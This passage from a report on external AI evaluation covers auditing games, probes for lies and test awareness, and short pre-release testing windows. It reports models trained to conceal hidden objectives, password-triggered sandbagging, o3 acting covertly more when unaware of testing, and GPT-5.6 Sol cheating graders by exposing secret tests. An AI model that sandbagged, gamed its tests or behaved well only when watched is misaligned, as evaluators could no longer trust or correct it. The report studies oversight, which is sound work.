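Later games build on one by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and then to conceal it. Reward hacking means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers want. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing what the flaw was, and three found it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team with only API access did not.

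The successful team had the training data as well as the weights, so its success is not clear evidence for the value of white-box access. Training data is outside-the-box access, and a developer could share it without opening the model. Sheshadri and colleagues credit this game with the idea of training a model on documents that describe its flaw. If the original training data contained such documents, a team could have found the objective by searching the text, without examining the model's activations. One team's failure is also weak evidence that queries could never have revealed the objective.

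*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute study, separated the kinds of access more clearly by testing whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model hides how capable it is. The auditors received five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden password. Using transcripts, prompting and probes, they classified one of the five correctly.

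Black-box methods did worst. One of the sandbagging models had learned to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. Probes for deception were more promising and correctly flagged one sandbagging model. But they also reacted to harmless habits the other team had planted as decoys, such as overusing double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

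The auditors were then allowed to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question sharply raised the score of one sandbagging model, the only one of the five they had earlier judged fit to deploy. Their final judgments were correct for two of the five models, which is still worse than guessing.

Training was better at recovering a hidden ability than at proving that a model had hidden one. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that one correct example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it also improved some of the honest models. A jump in score therefore doesn't show that a model was sandbagging. For an evaluator who mainly wants to know how dangerous a model could be, this matters less, because the score after training answers that question either way. (The passwords may have made the task easier than it would be with a model that had picked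 up sandbagging by itself.)

### Better prompting against white-box tools

Sheshadri and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor and made 16 attempts to identify each model's behaviour with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if the agent named the behaviour in any of its ten final guesses.

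With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The researchers then added other black-box tools. One was prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Another had the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training not to confess may not apply. A third dropped the chat format and had the model continue raw text.

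These tools didn't help when the agent had to think up its own inputs. Once a second AI model generated many varied inputs for it, the agent's success rate rose to 58.0% with text completion, 53.2% with the user's side and 51.6% with prefilling.

No white-box tool did as well. On the easiest group of models, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the agent's success rate was between three and four percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone. One tool, which steered models towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3% because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

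Still, the white-box tools sometimes found the right evidence and the agent failed to use it. For a model that cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, one tool found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. The agent, Haiku 4.5, is a small model. A human expert or a stronger agent might have done more with the same clue, so the comparison probably understates how much white-box tools can help a skilled evaluator. In the hardest group, no tool, black-box or white-box, beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

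In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found the same ranking in a different setting. They trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice suited to a woman while claiming not to know the user's gender. Another followed a coded instruction in its prompt, and a third gave hints about a secret word.

Prefilling and writing the user's side let an auditing model guess the first two secrets more than 90% of the time. Reading the activations also helped, but less. When a model refuses to answer a direct question, it may not need to represent its secret internally, in which case the activations would not reveal it. Almost none of the methods revealed the secret word.

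An earlier draft of the same work reported much better results for white-box methods on the secret word. The researchers later realised that their narrow training data had left an artificially strong trace of the secret in the activations, and the advantage disappeared once they mixed in unrelated conversations. Other tests that judge white-box tools by how well they find planted flaws may overstate the tools' abilities in the same way.

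However, neither comparison shows that an ordinary API account is enough. "Black-box" methods here include writing part of the model's reply and having the model write the user's turn, and Cywiński and colleagues describe the second as non-standard. Outside evaluators may have to ask for these options. They are worth asking for because a developer can provide them without revealing any weights.

### How much data can make up for missing access

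Planted-flaw games usually hold the auditor's other resources fixed. Goyal and colleagues varied three resources together to see whether more of one could make up for less of another. They trained a small neural network to carry out an audit, gave it a set amount of each resource, measured how well it did, and repeated this for every combination. Combinations that do equally well show roughly how much of one resource can replace a given amount of another.

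The first resource is access, which starts with the model's output alone, then adds its numerical confidence, and then its hidden layers, one at a time from the layer nearest the output. The second is data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts. The third is compute, meaning the size of the auditing network. Compute in this narrow sense has little to do with the usage caps that outside testers complain about.

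The first task was to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers and let the auditing network see between 4 and 100 queries. With a reasonably large auditing network, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Deeper access to the classifier cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This is to be expected, because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone and mostly needs enough of them.

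In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) got a similar result with models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as understating the risk for one group of patients, and had GPT-6 Astra investigate using only the models' predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

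The researchers also let Astra see the weights of two unflawed neural networks. Its descriptions of them accounted for 95.1% of the variation in their predictions, compared with 94.7% when it used queries alone. But of the problems Astra reported that a program could check, 60% failed the check, so someone would have to sort the real faults from the rest. These models also take only 25 inputs, which an auditor can explore far more thoroughly than what people might type to a chatbot.

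**Manipulated responses.** In Goyal and colleagues' second task, a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's response to a different input. The auditor has to spot the swap. The researchers simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers, choosing substitutes that changed the prediction but had similar confidence.

They scored the auditor by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the auditor gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.50 and perfect separation scores 1.

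With the prediction alone, the auditor stayed at about 0.50 however much data or compute it had, because a bare "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it. Averaged over the data and compute budgets, the confidence figure added 0.08 and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer, which is closest to the input and so probably keeps the most information about it, added another 0.05.

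So no number of queries would have replaced access here. But the total is still only about 0.69, and the simulated developer passed on the substitute's real activations. A developer who forged them would be harder to catch.

**Lies.** The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Their system prompts had told them either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a reply counted as a lie if a model gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise got right. The auditing network saw the question and the reply but not the system prompt. These are the average AUROC scores (the top left figure follows from the reported gain of about 0.17):

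| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to one of the model's hidden layers and 100 transcripts slightly outperformed an auditor with 30 times as many transcripts and no hidden layers. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. If this holds more widely, an evaluator could ask for only a small part of a model's activations and lose little of the benefit.

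This result may not hold even across these four models. With only the text of the replies, AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma, and Mistral's AUROC kept rising with deeper layers. A rule that sets the level of access by testing one model could be wrong for another.

Goyal and colleagues found a bigger problem when they tested the trained networks on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. In one, a model denied knowing something to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. In another, a model under similar pressure picked a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the pressured choices it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing.

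More data often made this worse. The networks had probably learned in part to recognise a model that had been told to lie, and the extra examples strengthened that tendency. An evaluator looking for deception in a new model doesn't know what kind of lie to train on, so 0.67 is a better estimate than 0.99 of how well such a probe would do.

All of these figures come from simulations. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers, and the third used open models on benchmark data. The auditors were trained networks, which can't follow up a strange answer with another question as a person would. The highest level of access tested was to activations, so the experiments don't show what an auditor could gain from training the model further. The charts show the best of 64 runs as judged on the test data, which makes every combination look somewhat better than it would in practice.

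### When a model recognises the test

The most pressing argument for deeper access is that a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this recognition, called **evaluation awareness**, is making black-box tests for deception and similar behaviour less useful. A deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well for the evaluator and badly afterwards.

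There is little doubt that current models often recognise tests. According to their system cards, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all produced text speculating about whether they were being tested. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model's output referred to being in a test so often that the results seemed unreliable.

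Apollo Research also has evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo's researchers edited o3's reasoning traces. Removing the passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

This is good evidence because the researchers changed one thing and observed the result. But it doesn't show that black-box tests of o3 were useless. If o3 acts covertly in 13.2% of trials, a tester who runs 20 independent trials has about a 94% chance of seeing at least one covert action. Evaluation awareness made o3 look about half as bad as it was, but the test still revealed covert actions. Black-box testing would be much less useful for a model that behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, since more trials would then add nothing.

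The o3 experiment also didn't involve activations. It required the ability to edit reasoning traces, which is more than standard black-box access provides but well short of access to the model's internals. The same is true of several other things Apollo Research requests as white-box access, including raw reasoning traces, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and further training. Charnock and colleagues place all of these in the first two of their three access levels, and they think leading companies could provide those two levels now. Only Apollo's requests for activations and steering need the third.

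The case for those two depends on models recognising a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found unverbalised evaluation awareness in 6.5% of its analysis of Mythos Preview, compared with 0.8% for the verbalised kind. In other work, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into English and found signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. An outsider who could read only the reasoning traces would have missed most of this.

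Anthropic also suppressed the representations linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. Apollo Research argues that if a company uses steering like this in its own tests, outside evaluators should get an equivalent. This seems to be its strongest request, and it holds even if steering turns out to be a poor method, because someone outside the company would then need to be able to show that.

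The broader claim that evaluators should assume a model's awareness of being tested distorts every black-box test is harder to accept. Apollo Research carries out such evaluations and would benefit from the access it recommends. It doesn't compare white-box access with the simpler remedy of making tests more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real work. Even with realistic tests, access to internals would help testers check whether the model had recognized the test, since it may not reveal this in its answers.

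### Whether the instruments are reliable

The reported rates of silent evaluation awareness depend on the accuracy of the probes used to measure it. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, points out a basic problem with many of these probes. Researchers usually train them on benchmark questions as examples of tests and on chat messages as examples of real use. Benchmark questions have a distinctive layout, often with lettered options, so a probe can tell the two apart by layout alone.

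She checked this on Llama 3.1 8B by rewriting real users' messages in a benchmark format. A probe trained in the standard way had learned to recognize what a benchmark looks like. It classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests and flagged none of the test prompts written as ordinary conversation.

Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of format and purpose. False alarms fell to 7.2%, and the probe flagged all the conversational tests. So careful training can fix the fault, at least for one small model. But the new probe may rely on another shortcut, because she tested it on held-out prompts from the same collections she used for training. Neither probe flagged any prompts from two well-known sets of safety tests, where evaluators would most want a warning.

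Heidari and colleagues avoided part of this problem. They found their probe's direction using 16 pairs of prompts that differ in whom the model is supposedly talking to, so the layout of benchmarks couldn't have shaped it. At the best layer, the probe separated tests from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. But they measured this on benchmark questions and chat messages, so differences in format may still account for some of the score.

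They also compared the probe's scores with what the models wrote. A second AI model rated how clearly each output expressed awareness of a test, and it gave a zero to at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. The correlation between the probe's scores and these ratings was weak, never exceeding 0.19 in absolute value, and for four of the six models a random direction in the activations did at least as well as the probe.

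This could mean that the models often recognise a test without mentioning it, which is what Apollo Research fears, or that the probe is measuring something else that differs between the two sets of prompts. These experiments can't show which explanation is right, because nobody has an independent record of when a model has recognised a test.

Steering activations towards "real use" didn't reliably reduce the models' remarks about tests, though there were few to begin with. Strong steering damaged the models, and Qwen3-32B sometimes returned nothing. If a steered model misbehaves more, an evaluator has to work out whether steering has revealed how the model really behaves or has damaged it.

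Probes and steering had some effect in these experiments, but Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no benefit from three tools for reading activations when they tested them on behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected odd behaviour from ordinary prompts and looked for its cause by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30.

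The researchers then gave an AI agent the original transcript and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of the tools, including the kind that had produced Anthropic's 16% figure. The agents with tools did no better than those that only read the transcript. This was true for two target models and for agents from three companies, even after the researchers had another AI model tune the instructions for each tool overnight.

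The tools often described both the prompt feature and the behaviour but rarely connected the two. When an edit changed the behaviour, the English descriptions of the activations stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Similar tools had helped in earlier auditing games. Behaviour produced by narrow training may leave clearer traces than behaviour that develops throughout a model's training. If so, the games overstate how useful the tools would be to a real auditor.

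Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the effect of an edit is an artificial task, and they didn't allow the agents to steer the model. Anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt instead of predicting its effect. But that favours queries, because the experiments that identified the causes needed nothing else.

Even a probe that works well in the laboratory can be hard to use. Suppose a probe flags 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, which is about what an AUROC of 0.99 allows. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, then 100,000 replies contain 100 lies, and the probe flags 95 of them along with 4,995 honest replies. Fewer than one in 50 flagged replies is a lie. The probe still reduces the number of replies someone has to read from 100,000 to about 5,000, which is useful if the evaluator has the staff to read them.

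When white-box tools find no flaws, evaluators also need to know how often those tools detect flaws that exist. They could estimate this rate by planting known flaws in a copy of the developer's model and checking how many the tools find. This would require permission to train the model as well as to read its internals. Planted flaws seem easier to find than natural ones, so the estimate would probably be too high.

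## What short testing periods and small budgets cost

Evaluators need time and computing power to use whatever access they have. Both matter most in tests for dangerous abilities, because the results depend partly on how much work the tester puts in.

### Why an ability score is a minimum

A capable model can fail a test because of poor elicitation, so its score is a lower bound on its ability that a better tester can often raise. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post the UK AI Security Institute wrote before February 2025, lists the usual methods. Testers can reword the prompt, adjust settings such as how random the answers are, train the model further on similar tasks, break its safeguards, or build software around it that supplies tools and queries it repeatedly. The institute used all of these and still thought it had a long way to go before it could claim to be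 near the most that a motivated actor could get from a model.

The value of repeated attempts is the easiest to calculate. If a model has a 2% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of completing it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.98ᵏ. That comes to about 10% for 5 attempts, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100. A tester who can afford five attempts will probably report that the model can't do the task. A criminal who wants to break into a computer can run the model a hundred times, and will know which attempt succeeded because the break-in works. (Repetition helps less when success is hard to recognise, as with a plan for a laboratory experiment.)

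Users also have more time than testers. They can look for better prompts and tools for as long as the model is available, so testers have to predict before release what users will later get the model to do. A tester who had a week will usually underestimate this unless they add a margin for later improvements.

Scores can be too high as well. UK AISI warns that this happens when testers tune their methods on the same tasks they use for scoring, so it keeps separate tasks for each purpose. A model can also raise its score by cheating.

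### What longer runs and bigger budgets reveal

Prime Intellect, an AI company, had 18 models work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to make the training of a small language model more efficient. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs, each with eight H200s, which are powerful AI chips. These are some of the best results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, where a lower number is better:

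| Model | After 24 hours | Final result | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days |
| Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 days |

A one-day test would have underrated all five models, some more than others. After a day, Sonnet 5 was 60 points ahead of Opus 4.8, but by the end it was 87 points behind. Some of this may be luck, since the table shows only each model's best run and the runs differ in length. Still, it suggests that a short test may get the models' order wrong as well as their scores.

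Hacking tests show a similar pattern. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's Opus 5 looked close to its Mythos 5 on two benchmarks for exploiting software when each model had two hours, but fell behind when each had six. An evaluator limited to two-hour runs would have missed most of what makes Mythos 5 the more dangerous model.

In September 2026, Epoch AI ran GPT-6 Astra on 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model solved two of them on a fixed budget of $300 or 72 hours per problem. It reportedly solved five across all attempts, which cost over $220,000. One attempt at every problem on the fixed budget would cost at most 68 × $300 = $20,400, so solving three more problems took more than ten times as much money.

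The cheap test was roughly right about how Astra does on a typical problem from the set, since at least 63 of the 68 remained unsolved even with the extra spending. But it missed more than half of the problems that Astra could solve. An evaluator testing for a dangerous ability needs to know about such rare successes, because one working attack can be enough to do the damage.

METR (2026) proposed in July that evaluators plot how well people and AI agents perform at each level of spending and find the budget at which people become better value than the AI. METR calls this budget the "expenditure horizon". For the NanoGPT speedrun, it estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The plot would also show whether a model was still improving when the tester's money ran out.

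### How long outside testers get

Developers and evaluators sometimes disclose how long a test lasted. miclchen collected these disclosures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model to help and spot-checking the results. The table below uses that list for every model except Claude Opus 5.5, whose figure comes from METR (2026).

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
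|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
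| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

OpenAI's system card for o3 gives a testing period of 15 days, which matches METR's figure of three weeks if OpenAI counted only working days. The list includes only tests whose length was disclosed, so it can't show how long tests typically last.

Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days where they used to get weeks. UK AISI's testing time did shrink between two consecutive Opus models, but METR's has not declined steadily. METR's testing periods were shortest in 2024 and early 2025, longest in mid-2025, and about two weeks after that. Only METR's access to GPT-5, which began four weeks before release, comes close to the 20 business days in the European code of practice, and METR spent three of those weeks actively working.

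UK AISI's early plan divided tests into tiers. The lightest, automated testing, takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. The next adds elicitation tailored to the model and new attacks on its safeguards, which takes one to two weeks. The most thorough tier, with full expert testing and sometimes studies of how much the model helps real people, can take several weeks. The institute may work faster now, but by those estimates three working days is barely enough to run the lightest tier.

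The order of the tiers makes this worse. UK AISI planned to run the heavier tests only if the lighter ones found something worrying, so if a rushed lighter test underrates a model, the heavier tests that could have corrected the mistake never take place. UK AISI acknowledged that it didn't know how often the lighter tests would miss something the heavier ones would find.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

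Evaluators can also decline to draw a conclusion. Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26. Anthropic released the model on February 5. According to the system card that miclchen quotes, Apollo expected that developing suitable experiments would take "a significant amount of time", and it decided not to give a formal assessment.

Heidari and colleagues describe an evaluator, probably Apollo, whose results were unreliable because the model had remarked on being tested. If it was Apollo, it needed new experiments, not more runs of the old ones. Designing tests that a model doesn't recognise takes research that nobody can schedule for the twelve days before a launch.

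Apollo's decision was more informative than a finding of no problems would have been, because it showed that Apollo did not consider its own evidence good enough. But the decision had no visible effect on the release, and it left Anthropic's own account as the main evidence on the model's alignment.

### Developers' staff are short of time too

A developer's own staff can also be short of testing time, although people who argue against outside checks usually assume they have plenty. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days, for its own staff as well as for outsiders. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 includes a section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure".

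Internal teams don't always elicit a model's abilities well either. In one of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, the model had to choose how often to take harmful actions without getting caught. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic considered the model "under-elicited" in this test, which undermined Anthropic's confidence in the result, and that it had no alternative test.

Outside evaluators sometimes have a larger computing budget than the developer. Prime Intellect points out that Anthropic's comparable internal test has the model work on a CPU node, which has no AI chips, and that OpenAI reported using a single H100 chip for less than a day. Prime Intellect gave each run eight newer chips for up to eight days. It could do this because it was testing publicly available models and had no release date to meet.

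When a developer's internal team is rushed, an outside check is more useful because there are more problems left to find. The developer's own failure to find problems is also weaker evidence than a reader might assume. Internal staff still have a large advantage because they can keep working with the model after the outsiders' access ends.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol helps distinguish the problems that more time could fix from those it couldn't. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon. It collects software tasks, estimates how long each takes a skilled person, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

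In June, METR (2026) had better access than most outsiders get. OpenAI supplied the final model and the railfree version, raw reasoning traces, a guide to setting up its own harness, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, it hid code in its interim submissions that exposed the secret tests METR would use for grading. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to score these attempts, and the result depended almost entirely on that decision:

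| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, which probably gives too low a figure because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success probably gives too high a figure, because finding a bug in the grading is a different skill from doing the work. Discarding the attempts seems fairer but left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

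With another few weeks, METR could have fixed the bugs, made the rules more explicit and run those tasks again. It thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so these changes might have produced many more attempts without cheating. The gap between 11 hours and 270 hours would probably have narrowed.

Even with more time to test GPT-5.6 Sol, METR would have been limited by its task suite. METR says that 270 hours is well beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable measurements. If the model had honestly solved nearly all of the long tasks, METR would have learned that the model's horizon was long, but not how long. Longer tasks are expensive to make. For example, having three people each complete a 70-hour task means paying for 210 hours of skilled work to get one data point, on top of the work of writing the task. METR can do this between releases,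 but the weeks before a release are too short.

METR's researchers were still struggling with measurement in November, even though they were evaluating models that were already public and had no launch to wait for. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

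METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and development (R&D) and that it fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Because its own measurement had failed, METR based this judgment on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion was probably right, but it was much less independent than a reader might expect from an outside evaluation.

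METR was also somewhat reassured about OpenAI's safety practices. OpenAI had noticed and reported that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, so METR thought it would also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. That inference is weaker, because catching a model that misbehaves openly is little evidence that a company would catch one that hides it well. METR warned that it would worry more if later models appeared to behave better, because they might only have learned to evade monitoring. It said no ordinary test before release could rule this out, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

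### Ten days with a model and eleven weeks inside the company

METR's two assessments of Anthropic in autumn 2026 covered similar questions with very different resources. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR had API access for ten business days and used five tasks, including a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun. In this evaluation, which it called "preliminary", METR tried to establish whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR did not assess alignment or compliance with Anthropic's thresholds.

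Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5* reports that METR found moderate improvements over Claude Fable 5.1 and no sudden jump. On long tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 showed weaknesses that a human specialist would probably avoid, and METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI R&D.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. Five tasks run through an API are decent evidence about what the model can do on similar tasks, but poor evidence about how fast the company is progressing, which depends on how its staff use the model and on models that outsiders haven't seen.

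From August 12 to October 29, METR worked with Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews with key staff, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

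The system card for another Anthropic model, Haiku 5.5, had given a figure of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider who could test only public models would have missed this, however much time they had.

The findings conflict less than they appear to. METR roughly estimates that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the total speed-up was 90%, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is below the doubling that Anthropic's system card discusses. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read both the assessment and Anthropic's policy, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Readers can't settle this themselves because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October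 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The longer assessment differed from the shorter one in access and information as well as time, so the comparison can't show how much the extra weeks contributed. They do seem to have mattered, because METR's view of the possible bottlenecks to progress changed several times as more detailed information arrived. METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, but if it had ended the assessment earlier, it would have published one of the views it later abandoned.

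### Money and staff

METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. It does not accept payment for its assessments, as its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains.

METR raised a lot for a nonprofit, but very little next to what the developers have. In October 2026, OpenAI pledged $200 million and Anthropic $150 million in computing credits and science tools to a single federal research programme, the Genesis Mission, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. OpenAI's pledge alone is nearly three times what METR raised, though these are credits, not cash, and nobody has said over how many years the companies will deliver them.

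However, limited access probably constrains METR more than money does before a release. With $71 million, it could pay for Epoch AI's attempts on the Erdős problems more than 300 times over. But it can't spend that much on an unreleased model if the developer caps its usage or ends its access after ten days.

Smaller evaluators run out of money, often before testing starts. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked it to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark using serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. To do this responsibly, he would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each vulnerability, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. A benchmark with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it.

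The shortage of people may be harder to fix. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with a flat no, partly because METR "is not sufficiently staffed" for the job. The six researchers METR now has inside Anthropic can't follow everything the company's training and safety teams do.

METR's output gives this complaint some support. For 2025, METR lists six reports on models it evaluated in partnership with developers, but for 2026 it lists only two, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It lists none on GPT-6 Astra. The drop may reflect a choice as much as a shortage, since METR has moved towards longer investigations inside companies.

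Gyges' conclusion is too strong if a "meaningful check" includes finding specific faults. In March 2026, months before the pilot at OpenAI, METR reported that one staff member had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Establishing that no serious faults remain would take far more people than METR has.

### Getting more out of a short test

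Evaluators and developers most often make a short test more useful by building on earlier work. METR had spent three weeks on GPT-5 and concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create certain risks. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it then had to establish only that the new model was an incremental improvement. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, which was in line with the trend.

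This saves a lot of work when the new model really is similar. But METR also had to know that OpenAI had made no risky changes to the model's architecture or training incentives, which an outsider can usually learn only from the developer. An evaluator who assumes that a new model follows the trend, as METR partly did with GPT-5.6 Sol, has little chance of noticing one that doesn't, and testing matters most for those models.

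Developers can also save outsiders time by sharing internal results, but the outsiders then have to trust those results or check a sample, which can be small. If a developer had wrongly graded 10% of its test items, an evaluator who regraded 20 items chosen at random would have an 88% chance of finding at least one error. The developer would have to hand over the items, the model's answers and the grading rules. Regrading also can't reveal that the developer skipped a test it should have run.

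Automated testing helps evaluators test more in a few days. But UK AISI advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, because they don't resemble real use and the grading can be wrong. Automation also doesn't shorten a task that takes the model itself a week. Prime Intellect's runs were fully autonomous, and Fable 5 still took more than eight days to reach its best result.

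Evaluators can ask narrower questions instead. In ten days, METR could say that Opus 5.5 was a moderate improvement on Fable 5.1, which is easier than finding the most Opus 5.5 can do. Comparisons like this work well if poor elicitation holds both models back equally, but the results for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 on the NanoGPT speedrun suggest that it may not.

Stating the budget as part of the question is safer. An evaluator can find out within a week whether a model completes a particular attack with a given harness in 20 attempts at $300 each. Whoever decides on the release still has to judge how much further someone with $200,000 and six months could get.

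## Checking the developer's evidence and reasoning

An outside evaluator can also check a developer's safety claims without running the model. The evaluator reads the developer's risk report, asks for the evidence behind its argument, and judges whether that evidence supports the conclusion. This kind of review can uncover facts that nobody could learn from the model's answers, such as what the developer rewarded in training or how it counted the results of an internal survey.

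The developer supplies the evidence, which is the weak point of this kind of review. Unlike a tester, who queries the model and sees whatever it produces, a reviewer mostly sees what the developer has kept, found and decided to share.

Anthropic's risk reports best show how much it matters to check a developer's evidence and reasoning, because METR published five reviews of them between October 2025 and November 2026.

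### The 2025 pilot

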